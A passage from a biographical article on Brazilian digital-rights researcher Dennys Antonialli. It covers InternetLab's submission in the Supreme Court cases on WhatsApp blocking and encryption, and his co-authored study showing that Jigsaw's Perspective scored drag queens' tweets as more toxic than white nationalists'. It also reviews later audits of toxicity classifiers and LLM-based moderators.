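InternetLab thought the police had plenty of other ways to gather evidence. They could obtain metadata with a court order, search seized phones, ask Apple for iCloud backups, or use undercover agents, as the Federal Police did before the 2016 Rio Olympics, when an agent joined WhatsApp and Telegram groups used by suspected terrorist sympathisers. None of these methods fully replaces live interception, since metadata does not reveal the content of a plan and seizing a phone alerts its owner to the investigation. Prosecutors also complained, in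 a technical note that InternetLab quoted, that Facebook and WhatsApp repeatedly claimed to answer only to the courts of their home country. InternetLab acknowledged that companies still used this argument for metadata, which they could provide despite encryption.

The submission was therefore less favourable to WhatsApp than its conclusion on blocks suggests. It called for Brazil to help negotiate new international rules for access to data, so that police could get what they legitimately needed without each country trying to impose its own law on others. Antonialli had reached much the same view in his thesis.

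### Fachin's opinion and the state of the cases

Fachin gave his opinion in May 2020. The Brazilian magistrates' association had argued that ADPF 403 was the wrong procedure because parties could challenge criminal judges' decisions through ordinary appeals. Fachin disagreed because conflicting decisions affected people all over the country and appeals could not settle the matter for everyone in time.

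He wrote in the STF's case that encryption protects rights essential to public life in a democracy. He considered it contradictory to make the internet less safe in the name of public safety. If the best scientific evidence showed that a measure harmed users' security, he argued, the state could justify it only if it was comparably certain of the gains elsewhere. He therefore voted to rule out any reading of the Marco Civil that would let a judge demand access to end-to-end encrypted messages or weaken an application's encryption by other means.

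This would prevent another order like the one from Duque de Caxias, but it is narrower than the outcome InternetLab wanted. InternetLab considered it unconstitutional to block an app for withholding any kind of user data, whereas Fachin's formal conclusion covers only encrypted messages and the strength of encryption. A judge could still try to suspend a company that refused to hand over metadata.

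Fachin thanked the participants in the hearing as a group and called their contribution fundamental. He listed *Keys under doormats* and an article by Abreu on strong encryption among the academic works he used, but did not list InternetLab's submission. His use of Abreu's article does not show that the submission, or Antonialli's speech, changed his vote.

In her opinion in ADI 5527, Weber also opposed forcing companies to weaken their encryption. Justice Alexandre de Moraes then asked for more time, which suspended both cases. It is unconfirmed whether the court has since decided them. Fachin has become the court's president and presided over the full court in March and April 2026, according to STF records.

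The STF was still divided over access to the kind of data that InternetLab had recommended as an alternative to reading messages. In August 2026 it suspended a judgment on whether the authorities can obtain IP data, which helps to identify an internet connection, without a court order. Justice Cristiano Zanin voted to require an order except in extremely urgent cases where someone's life is at risk, according to Jornal de Brasília's *STF suspende julgamento sobre acesso a dados de IP sem ordem judicial* (2026).

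## The study of automated content moderation, and his later career

In October 2017, four months after the WhatsApp hearing, InternetLab announced three subjects for its next two years of work: disinformation in politics, technology in cities, and artificial intelligence. It titled the last one "Are Automated Decisions Fair Decisions?"

InternetLab thought machine learning had enormous potential in government and business, but feared it could threaten privacy and reproduce distortions that keep some groups in a subordinate position. It was especially concerned about the global South, where these technologies arrive ready-made, built around other societies. It expected Brazil's lack of a general data protection law to make the problems worse. Antonialli had made a similar argument about American privacy standards in his thesis.

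His own research on automated decisions dealt with content moderation. He and two colleagues tested how software from a subsidiary of Google, one of InternetLab's funders at the time, scored tweets by drag queens in the United States.

### How Perspective scores a text

Large platforms receive far more posts than their staff can read, so they use software to sort them. Jigsaw (formerly Google Ideas) launched Perspective, a free tool for this purpose, in 2017. A website sends it a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool. Its users included the *New York Times* and Vox Media.

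Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions for labelling the training data let people mark a comment as toxic if it met either half of this definition. Friendly insults, which sound rude but don't drive anyone away, could therefore be labelled toxic even though they fall outside Jigsaw's published definition.

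The software also receives no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what they said before, so the same words get the same score whether they come from a friend or a stalker.

The score is easy to misread because Jigsaw normalised it against a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix that is rare in real discussions. Suppose that four out of five comments with a score of 0.8 in such a set are toxic, which gives odds of 4 to 1. On a forum where only one comment in twenty is toxic, the odds for the same score fall to 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%, so a moderator who took 0.8 to mean "80% likely to be toxic" would be badly wrong.

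### Drag queens and white nationalists

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, an article in the journal *Sexuality & Culture*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to measure the toxicity of tweets from prominent American drag queens, and compared their accounts with those of white nationalists. A considerable number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than the white nationalists'.

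Thiago Dias Oliva, the first author, had led InternetLab's research on freedom of expression. He had also written a 2015 book on sexual minorities and the limits of free expression in Brazil, according to his biography from CELE, an Argentine research centre on free expression. Antonialli was a co-author, but the order of authors suggests that Dias Oliva led the study.

The argument rests on what linguists call "mock impoliteness", insults that both sides understand as friendly. The works the three authors cite include a 2017 study by the linguist S. McKinnon of "reading", the exchange of witty insults, among drag queens backstage. McKinnon's title describes it as "building a thick skin for each other". On this view, the insults do some social good by helping people cope with hostility from outside. Dias Oliva and colleagues also read the tweets themselves and concluded that Perspective failed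 to recognise cases where conventionally offensive words had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech.

Suppose a drag queen replies to a friend's photograph with "Bitch, I hate you, you look incredible." The friend would take this as praise. But the message contains a common insult and a phrase that often appears in real abuse, and people who labelled comments for rudeness would often have marked such wording as toxic. Perspective would probably give it a high score. If a website held back everything above 0.7, a cut-off that researchers often use, the compliment would not appear. A politely worded message saying that gay people should not be allowed to teach contains no insult and might well pass.

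The authors found both kinds of error. According to *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, a later test of similar tools, their article includes ten examples of harmless or defensive speech that Perspective wrongly scored as toxic, and ten of hateful speech in polite language that it missed. Those misses help explain the comparison with white nationalists, because an extremist who avoids swearing can score lower than a comedian who swears in every tweet.

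They concluded that automated analysis that ignores the social purpose of such language may reinforce harmful biases, although its designers meant it to improve online discussion.

### From a score to a silenced voice

The article's title goes further than its measurements. Perspective only produces a score. A newspaper using it might delete a high-scoring comment, send it to a human moderator, or merely ask its author to reconsider. The researchers could collect only tweets that were still on Twitter, so high scores evidently had not led the company to remove them. The study gives good reason for concern about what could happen if a platform relied on these scores, but it did not measure censorship.

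Others have blurred this distinction. Leiden University titled a 2020 interview on automated moderation *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist*, which implies that platforms had actually reduced drag queens' reach. USC Viterbi's news article *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) mentioned earlier evidence that hate speech systems disproportionately flag posts by drag queens. If that refers to this study, it overstates the result.

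The comparison also depends on which accounts the authors chose. Many prominent drag queens perform under personas built on insult comedy, so their tweets may contain far more mock abuse than those of most LGBTQ people. Some individual drag queens scored higher than white nationalists, but this does not mean that drag queens did so as a group. The choice of accounts matters less when examining individual tweets, because a tool that misclassifies one friendly insult will probably misclassify others like it.

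The study also did not test InternetLab's original worry about the global South. It showed that Perspective could fail a minority in the country where Jigsaw developed it. Hartmann and colleagues cite better evidence on how the tool performs when exported. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10, but gave the same insult in English 0.97. A platform that relied on it in India could therefore miss abuse and leave people unprotected, whereas the harm drag queens faced came from finding abuse where there was none.

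There was already good evidence that Perspective handled some identities badly. Jigsaw itself had reported in 2018 that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" got high toxicity scores, and it later ran a public competition to find ways to reduce such bias. This was unusually open for a technology company. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch tested 198 phrases in English, French and German and described the results in *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*. Perspective was much more likely to rate phrases as toxic when they began "as a Black person" or "as a gay" than equivalent phrases with other descriptions.

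Friendly insults are a harder problem than these. Developers can weaken a model's association between the word "gay" and abuse by training it on more harmless sentences that contain the word. This does not work for "bitch", because the same sentence can be affectionate from one person and threatening from another. Software would need information about the people involved to tell the two apart. Collecting it creates a privacy risk, which Hartmann and colleagues warn would fall on the groups least able to bear it.

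### Later tests

Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without publishing a full record of the changes, so the scores in the study describe the tool only as it was then. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of text prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, with about 10,000 prompts moving from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moving the other way. A drag queen's tweet might therefore have scored much lower a few years later, but the overall change doesn't show whether any particular tweet would have.

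*Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, which is undated, returned to the twenty example tweets. It found some improvement in the main toxicity models but still considered the examples difficult. Language models did better when the testers gave them a definition of hate speech that took account of systemic discrimination. They got roughly 70–80% right when they answered directly, and did very well when they reasoned in steps over many attempts. But with only twenty tweets, each one changes the score by five percentage points, and the original researchers had picked them because Perspective got them wrong. The result shows that newer systems can handle some known failures, but gives little idea of how often they would fail on ordinary posts.

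The problem is wider than slurs. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a paper that introduced a dataset of queer slang, tested other classifiers and found that they rated examples with reclaimed slurs (insults adopted by the group they target) as the most toxic. But they could rate examples with drag terms such as "throw shade" and "drag family" just as high, although neither phrase contains an insult. Much of this slang comes from African-American and Latino communities, so an error that looks like bias against queer speech may also be bias against those communities.

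Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of reclaimed slurs in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQ and women's communities to judge 300 online texts, each containing one of three slurs. The annotators said whether they would report a text as hate speech if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and whether they would if the author did not. Perspective's scores were generally closer to their answers for authors outside the group, except on texts containing "bitch", the insult in the example above.

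This supports the main point of the drag queen study, but the annotators also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than would occur at random, their agreement was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the anti-Black one. Chance and colleagues, who had recruited the annotators through networks for AI researchers, argue that even members of a community cannot supply one correct answer.

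That makes it harder to say that a tool has misread a tweet. Dias Oliva and his colleagues probably had an easier task than the annotators, because they knew whose accounts they were reading. An isolated text gives a reader much less context. Still, a remark that an outside researcher takes as play might hurt a drag queen's friend, and a platform that exempted all in-group insults would leave that friend without help.

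By 2026 many platforms were moving from tools like Perspective to large language models, which can follow a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight such systems on the same 300 texts, with Perspective for comparison. Four of the eight were general-purpose models and four were built for moderation. They measured agreement with the majority of human annotators by Cohen's kappa:

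κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 overall. On the anti-Black slur, almost all scored below zero, and the best scored 0.04. Perspective ranked near the bottom at identifying reclaimed uses, though this test used its "identity attack" score instead of the toxicity score used in the drag queen study. WildGuard, a newer system, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but the test was rather unfair to it because its developers had designed it for conversations with chatbots, not social media posts.

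About 59% of the texts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labeled every text as reclaimed would have had that accuracy. Only two systems were more accurate, both after the researchers had given them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

Giving the models definitions did not always improve their judgment. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language did not break its rules, it identified reclaimed uses more accurately. On average, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model had mostly become more lenient, so it was more likely to miss real abuse. The general-purpose models in this audit, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, were well behind the best of late 2026, which might do better. But even a more capable model cannot determine that two people are friends if the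 platform sends it only one sentence.

Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw cited advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and offered no direct help with moving to another. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts and asked Jigsaw to release its models and labelling instructions. Unless it does, nobody will be able to repeat the drag queen study with the original tool.

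Perspective's influence will outlast the service, because Google and DeepMind have used it to remove "toxic" text from language models' training data. If the tool wrongly scored queer speech as toxic, the models had fewer chances to learn how people use it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that developers then used the same tool to evaluate some of those models, so the tests could not show what the filter had removed.

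### After InternetLab

Antonialli probably left InternetLab between June 2019 and the end of 2020. The programme of RightsCon (2019) lists him as InternetLab's executive director and as a speaker and moderator at sessions on 13 and 14 June. The journal record for the drag queen article (Dias Oliva and colleagues) lists him only under USP's law school and both co-authors under InternetLab. The article appeared in the journal's 2021 volume, but InternetLab had already counted it among its 2020 publications.

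He may have given USP as his affiliation because he took his doctorate there, rather than because he worked there. His teaching post had ended in 2018.

*InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2021-001-FB-FBR*, by Brito Cruz, Valente and colleagues, also suggests that Antonialli had left the centre. It gave Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, the centre's views on the suspension of Donald Trump's account in early 2021. Brito Cruz and Valente signed as directors, and Antonialli's name is absent. A list of signatories need not include every director, but it would be odd for the head of a centre not to sign a submission about one of his own subjects. None of these documents explains why he left.

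Brito Cruz (2024) used the title executive director in an article for *Revista USP*, the university's journal. The current executive director is Fernanda Campagnucci, who ran Open Knowledge Brazil until 2024, according to the Skoll Foundation.

The drag queen article is Antonialli's latest known publication, and a brief search found no later employer. He may well have had other jobs since, particularly at a company or law firm that does not publish staff biographies. His CV on the Lattes database would be the obvious place to look.
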